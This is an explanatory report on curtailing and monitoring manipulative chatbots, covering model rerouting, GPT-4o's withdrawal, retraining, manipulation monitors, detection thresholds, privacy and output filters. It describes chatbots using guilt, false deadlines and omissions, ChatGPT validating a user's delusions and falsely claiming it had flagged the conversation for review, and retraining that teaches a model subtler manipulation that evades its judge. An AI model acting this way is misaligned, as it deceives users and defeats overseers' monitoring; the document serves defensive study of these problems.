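A router, a program that decides which model answers each message, lets a company keep a model for most purposes while taking it off the conversations where it does the most harm. In *Building more helpful ChatGPT experiences for everyone* (2 September 2025), OpenAI announced that ChatGPT would switch to a reasoning model when the system detected signs of acute distress, whichever model the user had selected. Reasoning models work through a problem at greater length before replying and, in OpenAI's tests, followed safety guidelines more consistently.

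By late September OpenAI was testing the switch, and users who had chosen GPT-4o were complaining. Nick Turley, the head of ChatGPT, replied in a statement reproduced by Willison (2025) that the switch was temporary and applied to single messages, and that ChatGPT would tell users which model was active when they asked.

For a company dealing with manipulation, disclosing a change of model only to users who ask seems a poor choice. A user who has been manipulated without knowing it has good reason to object if the company also changes the model without telling her. A short notice beside the reply would remove that objection, although it might make the change feel more abrupt.

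Rerouting works only as well as the program that recognises risky messages. If the invented company's router recognised 70% of each day's 5,000 manipulative conversations in time, the other 1,500 would stay with the faulty model. Users whose harmless conversations were rerouted would also find the tone changing halfway through. To see whether rerouting works, reviewers need to sample conversations that stayed with the original model as well as those that moved. They should also test the replacement model on the same conversations, since it may have faults of its own.

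A company can change which model receives rerouted conversations as its models improve. On 3 October OpenAI released a version of GPT-5 Instant, one of its faster models, that it had retrained for these conversations. It said this version handled them as well as the reasoning model did, and began sending them to GPT-5 Instant instead.

### Restricting features and groups of users

Removing a feature can be faster than repairing it. The invented company could stop its chatbot from discussing paid plans and send users to an ordinary price page, so the chatbot would have no sales conversation in which to mention a fake deadline. It could also turn off memory, so that the model could not use fears a user had shared in earlier conversations to persuade them. O'Brien and colleagues suggest resetting a session after a set number of messages to limit what a model can do. If the chatbot is a companion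 or an adviser, a reset would also make it harder to build rapport, but a user seeking help with a complicated debt problem would have to explain it again.

The company can limit these restrictions to the people most at risk. OpenAI's parental controls, announced together with the rerouting, would let parents turn off memory and chat history on a teenager's account. Age-appropriate rules for replies would be on by default. But these people are hard to identify. Parental settings don't protect a teenager whose account isn't linked to a parent's, and adults in distress rarely say that they are.

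### Withdrawing a model that people are attached to

Companies have sometimes withdrawn a model within days. O'Brien and colleagues give two early examples: Microsoft took down its chatbot Tay after 16 hours because of toxic output, and Meta took down Galactica after three days because it made things up. Hardly anyone depended on either yet. By contrast, GPT-4o was available in ChatGPT for 641 days and was the default for 451 of them, according to *The User Side of AI Model Lifecycles* (Wu, 2026).

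OpenAI first removed GPT-4o for most users in August 2025, when it launched GPT-5. Users protested under the hashtag #Keep4o, and within days OpenAI restored the model for paying customers. In *Please, don't kill the only model that still feels human*, Lai (2026) analysed 1,482 English-language posts from nine days of the protest. About 27% expressed attachment to the model as a companion, and about 13% described depending on it for work. One user had relied on the model as a partner in a creative business and lost it without notice. A Japanese user quoted in *The GPT-4o Shock* (2025) described crying all morning.

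These posts show that the distress was real, but they are weak evidence of how common it was. Lai's sample came from only 381 accounts, all of which had chosen to use the protest's hashtag. Wu's later study also searched for the hashtag to collect its 61,846 posts.

Researchers disagree about what users' attachment to a model means. *Empathy Is Not What Changed* (2026) notes one researcher's warning that a model tuned for emotional attunement can lead its users to oppose its removal, which would make the attachment itself a safety concern. Wu treats users' experience as evidence a company should weigh, since a newer version may fail to replace what people valued in the old one. Both views can apply to the same person. Someone may have received years of useful help from a model that also flattered her, and her protest doesn't settle whether the model manipulated her. Either way, a sudden withdrawal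 hurts her, and the company that encouraged her to rely on the model bears some responsibility for that.

A company can phase a model out instead of removing it overnight. Lai found an association between the loss of choice and the shift from private grievances to a collective protest about users' rights, but the study couldn't show that one caused the other. Notice and a period of overlap between the old and new models would address part of that complaint. OpenAI has since given more of both. It gave about two weeks' notice before it retired GPT-4o from ChatGPT on 13 February 2026, and in May 2026 it announced periods of 30 days for GPT-4.5 and 90 days for o3. In an urgent case, a company could reroute the dangerous conversations immediately and give everyone else the full notice period.

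When it announced the retirement, OpenAI (2026) said that only 0.1% of users still chose GPT-4o each day. This figure probably understates the demand, because OpenAI had brought the model back only for paying customers. Even 0.1% of the 500 million weekly users that OpenAI reported in spring 2025 would be 500,000 people.

The withdrawal was also incomplete. According to OpenAI's *Retiring GPT-4o and other ChatGPT models* (2026), business and education customers could keep using GPT-4o in their custom versions of ChatGPT until 3 April, and outside developers could still reach the model through OpenAI's programming interface. Wu reports that the continuously updated version disappeared from that interface on 17 February, leaving a fixed version from November 2024 as the most recent. Quiroz-Gutierrez's *Panicked about losing GPT-4o, some ChatGPT users are building DIY versions* (2026) reported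 that some users tried to build their own replacements before the retirement. These replacements may lack the original product's routing and safeguards, so a withdrawal can leave the model's most attached users less protected than before.

Users' protests also affect the next model. OpenAI said that feedback from GPT-4o's users had directly shaped GPT-5.1 and GPT-5.2, which offered settings for warmth and enthusiasm. Warmth is different from sycophancy, but a company that adds it to satisfy attached users should rerun its sycophancy tests. Models can also produce small engagement hooks that nobody asked for. In March 2026 OpenAI updated GPT-5.3 Instant to reduce "teaser-style phrasing", such as "You'll never believe…".

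### Retraining, and how it can backfire

Retraining tries to remove a model's tendency to manipulate, whereas the other measures work around it. Engineers change the model's weights (the numbers that determine its output) by showing it better replies, or by rewarding good replies and penalising bad ones. They then have to retest everything else the model does, because training aimed at one behaviour can alter others.

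Retraining a model with a penalty for manipulation can fail if the judge, a second language model that flags manipulative replies, misses some of them. Suppose the invented company retrains its chatbot on conversations with users who want to cancel. The chatbot gets a reward of 1 if the user stays and loses a penalty *c* if the judge flags its reply. The figures are invented.

| Reply | Users who stay | Replies the judge flags | Average reward |
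|---|---|---|---|
| An honest goodbye | 5% | 0% | 0.05 |
| Open guilt | 20% | 90% | 0.20 − 0.90*c* |
| Apparent concern, with only the reasons to stay | 15% | 20% | 0.15 − 0.20*c* |

Without a penalty, guilt gets the highest reward. With a penalty of 0.3, the rewards are −0.07 for guilt, 0.05 for the honest goodbye and 0.09 for apparent concern, so training pushes the model toward apparent concern, the subtler tactic. This happens at any penalty between about 0.07 and 0.5. Honesty gets the highest reward only when the penalty is above 0.5.

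A manipulative reply earns more reward than an honest one as long as the penalty *c* for each flagged reply is smaller than *g*/*d*, where *g* is the extra reward from users who stay and *d* is how often the judge flags the manipulative reply. As *d* approaches zero, the penalty needed to deter the tactic grows without limit. The company can't make the penalty enormous, because real judges also flag some honest replies, and the model might stop telling users about genuine deadlines.

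The judge's figures would make this failure look like a success, because the share of flagged replies would fall from 90% to 20% while every reply remained manipulative. A different judge, or human readers who had no part in the training, could reveal the problem. Better still, the company could stop rewarding the model when users stay. The honest goodbye would then earn 0 and the apparent concern would earn −0.20*c*, so even a small penalty would favour honesty.

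Williams and colleagues saw a related effect when they filtered their training data and sometimes got subtler manipulation. Manipulative conversations that the judge missed stayed in the data with their high user ratings, so the model could still learn from them. But one experiment with simulated users doesn't show that retraining usually backfires.

OpenAI's retraining of GPT-5 in 2025 is a more encouraging example from a live product. OpenAI wanted the model to respond better to people showing signs of psychosis, suicidal thoughts or emotional reliance on the model, though only the last is close to manipulation. More than 170 clinicians helped, for example by writing ideal replies and rating the model's. The new version appeared seven weeks after the one it replaced. OpenAI's *Strengthening ChatGPT’s responses in sensitive conversations* (2025) reports three kinds of result, which the table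 below converts into reductions in undesirable replies.

| Subject | Live conversations, against the August GPT-5 | Automated tests, against the earlier GPT-5 | Clinicians' ratings, against GPT-4o |
|---|---|---|---|
| Psychosis, mania and similar | 65% | 89% | 39% |
| Self-harm and suicide | 65% | 61% | 52% |
| Emotional reliance | 80% | 94% | 42% |

All three measures improved, which is good evidence that the retraining helped. But the clinicians found smaller improvements than the automated tests did, even though they were comparing the new model with GPT-4o, which OpenAI had already described as worse than GPT-5 in these areas. OpenAI used the same written guides to teach the model and to track its performance, so the model may have learned the guides better than it learned what clinicians want. Less worrying explanations are also possible, since the sets of conversations may have differed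 and the clinicians agreed with each other only 71% to 77% of the time. For a company retraining a manipulative model, the smaller improvement found by independent clinicians is the safer figure to plan with.

### Copies the company cannot reach

All of these measures depend on the company controlling the computers that run the model. When a developer releases a model's weights openly, anyone can download them and run the model on their own machine. O'Brien and colleagues exclude such models from their framework because the restrictions would be "largely unenforceable".

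OpenAI can change ChatGPT's system prompt quickly, but in August 2025 it also released the weights of two models, gpt-oss-120b and gpt-oss-20b, for others to run and customise on their own infrastructure. If one of them turned out to manipulate users, OpenAI could publish a corrected version, but everyone with the old weights would have to choose to install it. Copies that people had already modified would need separate repairs. OpenAI's prompts, router and output filters would not help, because they are not part of the released weights. The weights do keep the effects of training done before release, but anyone who has them can undo those effects with further training.

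An operator that hosts its own copy of the model can still edit the prompt, switch models or withdraw the product, so it takes on most of the responsibility for curtailing the behaviour. Someone running the model at home has no operator to do this for them. A developer planning an open release should therefore test the model for manipulation before publishing it.

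## Monitoring conversations for manipulation

A company that has changed its model still needs to find the manipulation that remains. The company could use the random sample to estimate how many of the invented chatbot's 1,000,000 daily conversations are manipulative, but not to list them all. A monitor running on every conversation can list them, so the company can find the affected users, trace a tactic to one operator's product and notice tactics it hasn't seen before.

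To build a monitor, the company lists the manipulation tactics it wants to detect, has people label examples, and measures how well the labelers agree. It then chooses a program to reproduce their judgements, decides how suspicious a conversation must look before the program flags it, and decides in advance who will act on a flag.

### Writing a codebook and labelling examples

A codebook lists the tactics to look for, with a definition of each and rules for borderline cases. *ChatbotManip* (Contro, Deol and colleagues, 2025) defines seven tactics in one sentence each. It defines gaslighting, for instance, as causing someone to doubt their own judgement so that they rely more on the manipulator's advice. *MentalManip* (2024), a collection of film dialogue, lists 11 techniques and, separately, five vulnerabilities that a manipulator can exploit. Smith and colleagues grouped 17 tactics into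 emotional, cognitive and social pressure.

A general list like these is a starting point, because products have their own tricks. The seven in *ChatbotManip* include guilt-tripping but not false deadlines. For the invented chatbot, part of the codebook might look like this:

| Tactic | Label it when | Don't label it when | What the labeller needs |
|---|---|---|---|
| False urgency | The reply gives a deadline that doesn't exist | The offer really does end then | That day's price list |
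| Guilt | The reply treats leaving as letting someone down | The user asked for reminders of her goal | The earlier messages |
| Flattery | Praise leads into a recommendation and gives no reason for it | The praise is for something specific she did well | The whole reply |
| One-sided comparison | The reply leaves out a cheaper option that meets her stated need | That option isn't open to her | The list of plans and her account type |

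Two of the four rows require facts that aren't in the conversation. If labellers don't get those facts, they will guess, and the monitor will learn from their guesses.

A codebook can also grade severity. In *Who's in Charge?*, Sharma, McCain and colleagues (2026) rated 1.5 million conversations with Anthropic's chatbot Claude, from one week in December 2025, for "disempowerment potential", which overlaps with manipulation. The term covers the potential for a conversation to distort a user's beliefs, or for the user to hand over moral judgements or personal decisions to the model. They rated each kind of potential on four levels, from none to severe. Failing to correct a mistaken statistic counted as mild distortion of beliefs, while confirming a delusion about a government plot counted as severe.

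The labellers need training too. Contro and colleagues accepted only people who scored 100% on a test in which they matched tactics to definitions, completed a difficult English comprehension task and labelled a sample conversation.

Manipulative conversations are hard to find for labeling. At a prevalence of 0.5%, a thousand random conversations contain about five. *MentalManip* dealt with the same problem by searching for phrases that often occur in manipulative talk. A company can add replays of its saved configuration and conversations that users complained about. But a phrase search finds only manipulation that uses the expected phrases, and a set built this way contains far more manipulation than live traffic does.

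The set also needs rude but honest replies and polite but manipulative ones. According to Dartmouth's *Can Large Language Models Identify Manipulative Language?* (2024), language models, especially small ones, tended to mistake swearing and general toxicity for manipulation. Further training on existing data about toxicity or mental health didn't help.

### Measuring agreement with Cohen's kappa

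At least two people should label the same examples independently. The share of labels on which they agree is a poor measure when manipulation is rare, since two people who never flag anything agree every time. Cohen's kappa corrects for the agreement that chance alone would produce:

κ = (pₒ − pₑ) / (1 − pₑ)

Here pₒ is the observed share of agreement and pₑ is the share expected by chance. Suppose two people label 100 replies. Each marks 10 as manipulative, but only 5 of these are the same replies, and both pass another 85. They agree on 90 replies, so pₒ is 0.90. If each had marked 10% at random, they would be expected to both mark 1% of the replies and both pass 81%, so pₑ is 0.82. Kappa is then (0.90 − 0.82) / (1 − 0.82), or 0.44. A kappa of 1 means perfect agreement, and 0 means no more agreement than expected by chance.

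Smith and colleagues got similar values in a pilot for DISARM, their interface that shows users a chatbot's tactics. Two of them independently labelled 100 replies from a manipulative chatbot, and their kappas ranged from 0.352 to 0.486, which they describe as moderate agreement. The labels from a language-model classifier barely matched theirs, with kappas from 0.010 to 0.106.

The researchers gave up on using a classifier to detect manipulation. Instead, they made their chatbot choose a manipulation tactic from a list before writing each reply, and the interface displayed its choice. This worked for an experiment in which they had told the chatbot to manipulate. A model that manipulates without instructions has no such list, so a company would still need a classifier, and Smith and colleagues say that building a reliable one is an open problem.

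Contro and colleagues report much better results. They had GPT-4o, Gemini 1.5 Pro and Llama 3.1 405B write conversations between a user and a chatbot that used a named manipulation tactic, tried to be persuasive, or was simply helpful. People then judged whether the chatbot was manipulative. Their agreement was 0.61 on Krippendorff's alpha, a measure related to kappa that works for more than two labellers. When given the definitions and asked the same question, Gemini 2.5 Pro had a precision of 87% and a recall of 96%. Its F1 score, which combines the two on a scale from 0 to 1, was 0.91.

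Differences between the studies help explain this gap. Contro and colleagues asked for conversations of at least ten turns, so a reader had several chances to notice the tactic. Smith and colleagues labelled single replies, each using at most one tactic. Contro and colleagues also asked the model generating *ChatbotManip* to score how well its conversation represented the tactic, which probably encouraged obvious examples, whereas Smith and colleagues instructed their chatbot to conceal its agenda.

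A monitor's accuracy also depends on what it is asked. When Gemini also had to name the specific tactics, its average F1 score fell to 0.62. People agreed less about tactics too, with alphas from 0.17 for negging (making someone feel bad about themselves so that complying seems like a way to feel better) to 0.59 for peer pressure.

The mix of examples also inflates the headline score. By the paper's counts, people judged roughly two-thirds of the conversations manipulative, so a program that flagged every conversation would have an F1 score of about 0.80, close to the 0.81 of the small model that Contro and colleagues trained. Gemini did better. Assuming the same two-thirds share, its result converts to a kappa of about 0.7, so different statistics don't fully explain the contrast with the DISARM pilot.

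Kappa depends on the proportion of replies each labeller marks. If the two people in the example above had each marked 50 replies and still agreed on 90 of the 100, kappa would have been 0.80 instead of 0.44. Alpha behaves in a similar way, so Contro and colleagues also report Gwet's AC1, which is less sensitive to one label being much more common than the other. For emotional blackmail, alpha was 0.24 and AC1 was 0.76. A company should therefore record any agreement figure together with the number of examples each labeller marked, and should not reject a codebook on a low kappa alone.

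Raters agree much more when the question is narrow. *Emotional Manipulation by AI Companions* (2025) examined only how companion apps reply when a user says goodbye, using six categories such as "premature exit" and "fear of missing out". Its two raters had agreement scores of 0.91 to 1 on each of six apps. On average, 37.4% of these replies were manipulative in five of the apps, and none were in the sixth. For the invented chatbot, "Does this reply to a cancellation request make the user responsible for someone's disappointment?" is likely to work better than "Is this reply manipulative?"

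### A prompted model or a trained classifier

The quickest monitor to set up is a general language model that receives the codebook and a conversation and marks each tactic as present or absent. Changes to the codebook take effect immediately. A small classifier trained on the labelled examples costs less to run but needs new labels whenever the tactics change.

In Contro and colleagues' tests, the small classifier nearly matched Gemini's average score across all labels (0.60 against 0.62), but was further behind in judging whether a conversation was manipulative at all. Adding five labelled examples to Gemini's prompt did not change its average score. *Is this Chatbot Trying to Sell Something?* (Deol, Contro and Brandao, 2025) tested how well models detect covert sales tactics in 630 simulated conversations. GPT-4 with a few examples in its prompt was right in 86% of cases, and a small trained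 model in 79%. Newer models have since replaced those in both studies, so a company should run its own comparison instead of relying on these scores.

Running a large model on a million conversations a day is expensive, and most of them involve nothing sensitive. Sharma and colleagues first used a smaller model, Claude Haiku 4.5, to discard conversations such as purely technical requests, then used a larger one, Claude Opus 4.5, to rate the rest. The first step kept almost 90% of the conversations with moderate or severe ratings, so more than a tenth never reached the larger model.

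More than 95% of the larger model's ratings were within one level of a human's. This is a lenient standard on a four-level scale. If a person rates a conversation "moderate" and the model rates it "mild", the two ratings count as agreeing, but a monitor that relies on the model to flag conversations rated "moderate" or higher would miss the conversation.

### One reply, a whole conversation or a user's history

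Checking each reply separately is fast and shows reviewers the exact sentence at issue. But the same sentence can help one person and harm another. Psychiatric Times (2026) gives the example of a chatbot telling someone with paranoid beliefs that it understands why they feel everyone is against them. The reply contains no banned phrase and might comfort someone who has had a bad week at work.

A partial solution is to judge a message in the context of the messages before it. Phang, Lampe and colleagues (2025) did this in *Investigating Affective Use and Emotional Well-being on ChatGPT*, a study by OpenAI and the MIT Media Lab. Five of their classifiers checked a whole conversation for broad themes such as loneliness or dependence. If one found its theme, narrower classifiers looked for specific signs, such as the assistant calling the user by a pet name.

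Some manipulation is visible only over a whole conversation. When Sharma and colleagues grouped the conversations that could distort users' beliefs, they found that in most groups the model endorsed more beliefs, or stranger versions of them, as the conversation went on. A monitor that rates each reply separately might rate them all as mild.

Long conversations also produce more false alarms if one suspicious reply is enough to flag them. Suppose the monitor wrongly flags 0.1% of harmless replies, independently of one another. It will flag about 1% of harmless conversations with ten replies, but 26% of those with 300. Phang and colleagues acknowledge this bias in their classifiers. A company can reduce it by flagging a conversation only when several replies, or a minimum share of them, are suspicious, but the monitor would then miss a conversation where the only manipulation is a single fake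 deadline.

Other patterns develop over weeks. The chatbot might mention a user's loneliness once in each conversation, shortly before recommending the paid plan, and no single transcript would look alarming. Morrin et al. (2026) argue that mental-health risk in chatbot use also develops over time. Phang and colleagues linked the classifiers' labels to account identifiers and tracked about 6,000 heavy users of ChatGPT's voice mode for three months. They found that a small number of users accounted for a disproportionate share of the emotional cues, which an average over all conversations would hide. An account's history can still be incomplete, because people use several accounts or move to another chatbot. It is also a record of someone's emotional life, so the company needs a strong reason to compile it.

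A company can detect some repeated tactics without keeping records of individual users. *Post-Deployment Observability as a Foundation for Well-Being-Aligned Human–AI Co-Evolution* (Skumanich and Kim, 2026) proposes watching for patterns across all of a system's output, such as the same argument recurring in unrelated sessions, and leaving the interpretation to people. The paper doesn't test this design, but it suits the fake deadline well. If the chatbot tells thousands of users that an offer ends tonight, thirty nights in a row, a daily count of the phrase is enough to expose the tactic.

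### Manipulation that leaves no trace in the text

Suppose a user asks which plan would help her keep track of her debts, and the chatbot replies, "The paid plan tracks up to ten debts and sends you reminders." The reply is true, and it is good advice if the free plan doesn't track debts at all, but if the free plan has the same features, the reply steers her by leaving that out. The transcript is identical in both cases, so neither a person nor a better language model can tell from the text alone which one it is.

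Selective evidence is just as hard to detect. A chatbot steering a user to stay in her job could cite three accurate statistics about unemployment and omit two about rising wages in her field. None of the seven definitions in *ChatbotManip* covers omission, so its scores don't show whether a monitor could detect such omissions.

The company has to compare the reply with something outside it to find omissions. It can give the monitor a current list of its own plans and prices, with the facts that any fair comparison must mention. It can also replay conversations with different system prompts. If the chatbot mentions the free plan in 180 of 200 replays with a neutral system prompt and in 40 of 200 with the operator's prompt (invented figures), the operator's instructions are suppressing that fact, even though no single reply proves it.

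This comparison works less well for open-ended advice. Nobody can list everything relevant to leaving a job or a marriage, so every reply omits something, and reasonable labellers will disagree about which omissions matter. If both configurations omit the same facts, comparing them won't reveal the omission.

Users' later messages provide limited evidence. Sharma and colleagues looked for signs of actual harm, such as regret or actions based on false beliefs. They found signs of distorted beliefs in 0.048% of conversations and of distorted actions in 0.018%. They think these figures are probably lower bounds, because someone who regrets taking a model's advice may never return to say so. Users may also express no regret because they never learned about the free plan.

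### Setting the threshold

A monitor can usually give each conversation a score, and the company chooses the threshold above which a score becomes a flag. Lowering the threshold catches more manipulation but also flags more harmless conversations. Precision, the share of flags that are right, depends on how common manipulation is:

precision = πr / (πr + (1 − π)f)

Here π is prevalence, r is recall and f is the false-positive rate. For the invented chatbot, π is 0.5%. With a recall of 80%, the monitor flags 4,000 of the 5,000 manipulative conversations each day. A false-positive rate of 1% sounds low, but it applies to the other 995,000 conversations and adds 9,950 wrong flags. Only 4,000 of the 13,950 flags, or 29%, are right. Other thresholds might give these results:

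| Threshold | Recall | False-positive rate | Flags a day | Right flags | Precision |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Low | 90% | 3% | 34,350 | 4,500 | 13% |
| Medium | 80% | 1% | 13,950 | 4,000 | 29% |
| High | 50% | 0.1% | 3,495 | 2,500 | 72% |

The best threshold for flagging a conversation depends on what the flag is for. A low threshold may suit a search for conversations in which the model encourages users to stop taking medicine, because missing one could lead to a death. A high threshold is enough for finding examples of fake deadlines to send to an engineer.

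A monitor's precision falls as the behaviour it looks for becomes rarer. Sharma and colleagues found the severe form of belief distortion in 0.076% of conversations. If the invented monitor looked for something that rare with the same error rates, fewer than 6% of its flags would be right. Restricting the monitor to risky subjects improves its precision. The same study found moderate or severe disempowerment potential in about 8% of conversations about relationships and lifestyle, but in under 1% of those about software development, which made up around 40% of use. If 4% of the invented chatbot's conversations about family quarrels were manipulative, 77% of the monitor's flags on them would be right.

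This arithmetic also shows why a company can't expect a detector to be as precise in real use as it was on a dataset. Gemini's 87% precision was measured on conversations that were mostly manipulative. If two-thirds of them were, its results imply that it also flagged nearly 30% of the harmless ones. At that rate, the invented company would get about 290,000 false flags a day, and under 2% of its flags would be correct. The harmless conversations in *ChatbotManip* were probably harder to classify than everyday ones, since many came from models told to persuade or manipulate. Even so, Contro and colleagues warn that their detectors would produce too many false positives in real use.

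A second check can remove most of the wrong flags. If a more careful program checks the 13,950 flagged conversations with a recall of 90% and a false-positive rate of 5%, it keeps 3,600 of the 4,000 correct flags and about 498 of the 9,950 wrong ones, so precision rises to 88%. Total recall falls from 80% to 72%, because the second check drops 400 manipulative conversations and can't recover the 1,000 that the first one missed.

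These figures hold only if the two checks make independent errors. Two similar language models that use the same codebook and lack the price list will mistake the same genuine deadlines for fake ones. If the second check confirmed half of the first one's wrong flags, precision would be only 42%. The second check should therefore have information the first one lacks, such as the price records or the earlier part of the conversation.

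Human reviewers read the conversations that are still flagged after the second check. If each conversation takes three minutes, reviewing the remaining 4,098 would take about 205 hours a day, compared with about 700 for the original 13,950. The hypothetical company might still prefer to review only the conversations flagged as critical and a random share of the rest.

The number of flags doesn't reliably show whether manipulation is increasing. The first check would produce about 17,900 flags a day if manipulation doubled to 1% of conversations, but also if manipulation stayed the same and the false-positive rate rose from 1% to 1.4%. The false-positive rate could rise this way during a genuine limited-time offer, when many of the chatbot's replies mention real deadlines. Reviewers can distinguish the two cases by checking a random sample of flags, since precision would rise to 45% if manipulation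 had doubled and fall to 22% if only the false-positive rate had risen.

Recall is harder to check, because missed cases make up only about 0.1% of the 986,050 unflagged conversations. A random sample of 2,000 would contain about two. Reviewers can find more by reading conversations that scored just below the threshold, but these won't reveal a tactic that the monitor doesn't recognise at all.

### When nobody acts on a flag

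In May 2025, ChatGPT persuaded Allan Brooks, a Canadian small-business owner, that he had made a mathematical discovery that the fate of the world depended on. Their conversation lasted about 300 hours and contained over a million words. Steven Adler, a former safety researcher at OpenAI, studied the transcripts with Brooks's permission and describes in *Practical tips for reducing chatbot psychosis* (2025) how OpenAI's own safety tools repeatedly flagged ChatGPT's messages.

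Adler had applied the tools himself after the event, using classifiers that OpenAI had released as part of its research with MIT, apparently those of Phang and colleagues. According to *Ex-OpenAI researcher dissects one of ChatGPT’s delusional spirals*, he found that more than 85% of ChatGPT's messages in a sample of 200 showed "unwavering agreement" with Brooks, and more than 90% affirmed that Brooks was unique.

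It isn't known whether OpenAI was running these classifiers on live conversations at the time. The company had called its research with MIT a first step and hadn't committed to using the tools, and Futurism noted that it hadn't said whether it used them. In an interview for *An ex-OpenAI researcher's study of a million-word ChatGPT conversation* (Nolan, 2025), Adler said that OpenAI had classifiers able to detect the excessive validation but that the signal was "disconnected from the rest of the safety loop". That could mean that the classifiers produced flags nobody used, or that nobody had connected them to live conversations. In the reply Nolan quotes, OpenAI said the conversations involved an earlier version of ChatGPT and listed later improvements, but didn't mention classifiers.

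The analysis shows that existing tools could recognise an extreme case, but not how many harmless conversations they would also have flagged. A high level of agreement may be common in ordinary chats. Phang and colleagues themselves recommend the classifiers for describing patterns of use, not for precise judgements about individual interactions.

Brooks's attempts to report the problem also failed. When he realised what had happened, ChatGPT told him it had marked the conversation for human review, which it could not do. He then wrote to OpenAI's support team about psychological harm. The team first sent advice on changing the name ChatGPT used for him and the memories it stored, then general information about the model's errors. Adler recommends staffing support teams properly and testing whether a chatbot describes its own abilities honestly.

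A company should therefore decide what each kind of flag triggers before it turns the monitor on. In the invented company, a critical flag could go to an employee on duty, who must read the conversation within an hour and is authorized to reroute similar ones. A confirmed fake deadline could go into a daily count for each model version and operator, and an engineer could start replays if any count jumps. When a user complains, support staff could check whether the monitor has flagged her conversations, so they would have evidence to consider alongside a report like Brooks's. The company should also count the flags that nobody opened on time, because a growing backlog means that staff aren't acting on what the monitor finds.

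The company can also use flags to block replies before users read them, but it then has only seconds to decide. It should keep at least one monitor that it doesn't use to retrain the model, so that this monitor can still catch a model that has learned to evade the judge used in training.

### The privacy cost of reading conversations

People tell chatbots about their debts, illnesses and marriages, often because they don't want to tell another person. Monitoring for manipulation is especially intrusive because the conversations most worth checking are often the most intimate. Companies already scan conversations for other reasons. OpenAI (2025) describes combining human review with classifiers that check text, images and audio in real time for harmful material such as child sexual abuse images. But a user who accepts a scan for illegal images may still object to an employee reading about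 her divorce to check whether the chatbot flattered her.

Low precision adds to the loss of privacy. If reviewers read every conversation flagged by the first check, they would read 9,950 harmless ones a day. After the second check they would read about 498, so the second check protects privacy as well as saving time.

The company can also monitor conversations without letting any person read them. In Phang and colleagues' analysis of live ChatGPT use, classifiers labeled over 3 million conversations, and the researchers kept only the category labels. Nobody can then read a conversation to check whether a surprising label is wrong. The researchers checked each classifier only against a small set of internal examples.

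Sharma and colleagues kept more detail by using Clio, Anthropic's tool for analysing conversations without exposing them. A language model describes the relevant behaviour in each conversation, the software groups similar descriptions, and a model summarises each group without quoting anyone. Analysts can learn, for instance, that many users are asking the model to write their romantic messages word for word, without reading any of those messages. This design also limited the study to single transcripts, so the researchers couldn't follow a person across conversations. The summaries help analysts discover tactics, but engineers can't use them to replay a conversation.

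The monitor could also run on the user's phone or computer. Deol and colleagues suggest this for detecting sales tactics, with a model small enough that conversations needn't leave the device. The device could then send the company only a count of detections, or warn the user and send nothing. Small models are less accurate, though. In the abstract of its 2026 version, which appears on Civic and Responsible AI's *AI oversight* page, *ChatbotManip* no longer describes its small model as comparable to Gemini and says that on-device monitoring needs more work.

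For some purposes, the company can use public conversations instead of its own users'. WildChat is a public set of a million chats from people who agreed to the release of their anonymised transcripts in exchange for free use of ChatGPT models. Researchers at OpenAI used it to predict the rates of undesirable behaviour in live use of several GPT-5 models, and their predictions were within a factor of about three on average. If the true rate were 0.5%, an error of that size could put the estimate as low as about 0.17% or as high as 1.5%. This is accurate enough for deciding what to look for but too rough to show whether a fix has halved the problem. The conversations also date from 2023 and 2024, so they contain little about how people use chatbots now.

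If the company protects privacy by keeping only labels without account identifiers, it can't contact the users whom the chatbot misled. It could store, separately from the transcripts, a list that links flagged conversations to accounts, let only a few employees open it, and delete each entry once the case is closed. The company should tell users about the monitoring and the list before they start talking to the chatbot, because concealing them would add another hidden practice to the one it is trying to stop.

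Privacy also makes it hard for outsiders to check a company's claims. Employees of OpenAI and Anthropic ran the two large studies of live conversations described here, and nobody else can rerun them on the same data. Adler, quoted by Santa Clara University, cautions that companies are more inclined to publish material that makes them look good. An independent auditor could test the monitor on conversations users have donated and publish the monitor's recall and false-positive rate, without seeing other users' conversations.

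## Filtering and rewriting replies

An output filter scores each draft reply and blocks or changes those that look manipulative before the user sees them, whereas a monitor usually finds manipulation after the user has read it. Filtering doesn't change the model, which remains just as likely to write manipulative drafts, so the company has to keep the filter running for as long as it uses the model.

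### Holding the reply or checking it as it appears

A language model writes one token (a word or part of a word) at a time, and most chat products show the words as they arrive. A filter can hold the reply until it is complete and then check it, or check it as it is being written. Suppose the invented chatbot writes 30 words a second, and a long reply has 300 words in 20 sentences. Suppose also that the filter takes half a second to check a sentence and one second to check the whole reply.

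| What the filter checks | Wait before the first words appear | What the user has read when the filter acts |
|---|---|---|
| The whole reply, before display | 11 seconds | Nothing |
| Each sentence, before display | 1 second | The earlier sentences |
| Each token, as it appears | Almost none | Everything up to the flagged words |
| The whole reply, after display | None | Possibly all of it |

*SentGuard* (2026) proposes checking replies one sentence at a time. Its filter holds each finished sentence and checks it while the model writes the next one, so only the first sentence causes a noticeable wait. The paper argues against checking every token because fragments of a sentence mean little alone, which makes the filter's decisions unstable and causes false alarms. *Constitutional Classifiers++* (Cunningham, Wei and colleagues, 2026) describes a partial remedy for this problem that Anthropic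 uses against requests for help with weapons. The classifier averages its scores over neighbouring tokens, so one odd word is unlikely to trigger it. If triggered, it blocks the rest of the reply.

Dangerous content can often be detected early in a reply. The detector in *From Judgment to Interference* (2025) read an average of 18% of the tokens and performed about as well as detectors that read complete replies. Manipulation may take longer to detect. Praise can look harmless until a sales recommendation follows it, and a chatbot that has left out the free plan could still mention it in the last sentence. A filter for one-sided comparisons therefore has to hold the reply until it is complete. The company could limit this delay to conversations about prices, cancellation or medicines, and show other replies as the model writes them.

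Checking a reply after it is displayed avoids delaying it. *Exstill* (2026), a paper on processor design, reports that OpenAI sometimes runs its slower safety model separately from the reply for this reason, and uses smaller classifiers to choose what that model assesses. If the reply gives a false deadline, a late check can still help if the correction arrives before the user pays. It helps much less when the reply makes the user feel guilty, because she may feel that as soon as she reads it.

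### One reply, six actions

Suppose a user asks how to close her account, and the chatbot drafts this reply: "I thought you were serious about sorting your life out. The paid plan is half price until midnight, and it reminds you before each bill is due." In fact the price will be the same tomorrow, and the free plan sends the same reminders. The table shows what each action might produce.

| Action | What she reads | What survives |
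|---|---|---|
| Block | "Sorry, I can't show this reply." | No tactic, but no answer either |
| Generate again | "Most people find the second month easier. What would help you stay?" | The attempt to keep her, now through social pressure |
| Choose the least manipulative of several drafts | "I'd hate for you to lose your progress. The paid plan can help you keep it." | Milder guilt that sounds like concern |
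| Remove the offending passages | "The paid plan reminds you before each bill is due." | The suggestion that the free plan doesn't |
| Rewrite in neutral language | "Closing your account may interrupt your progress. The paid plan is half price until midnight and includes bill reminders." | The false deadline, the omission, and a trace of the guilt |
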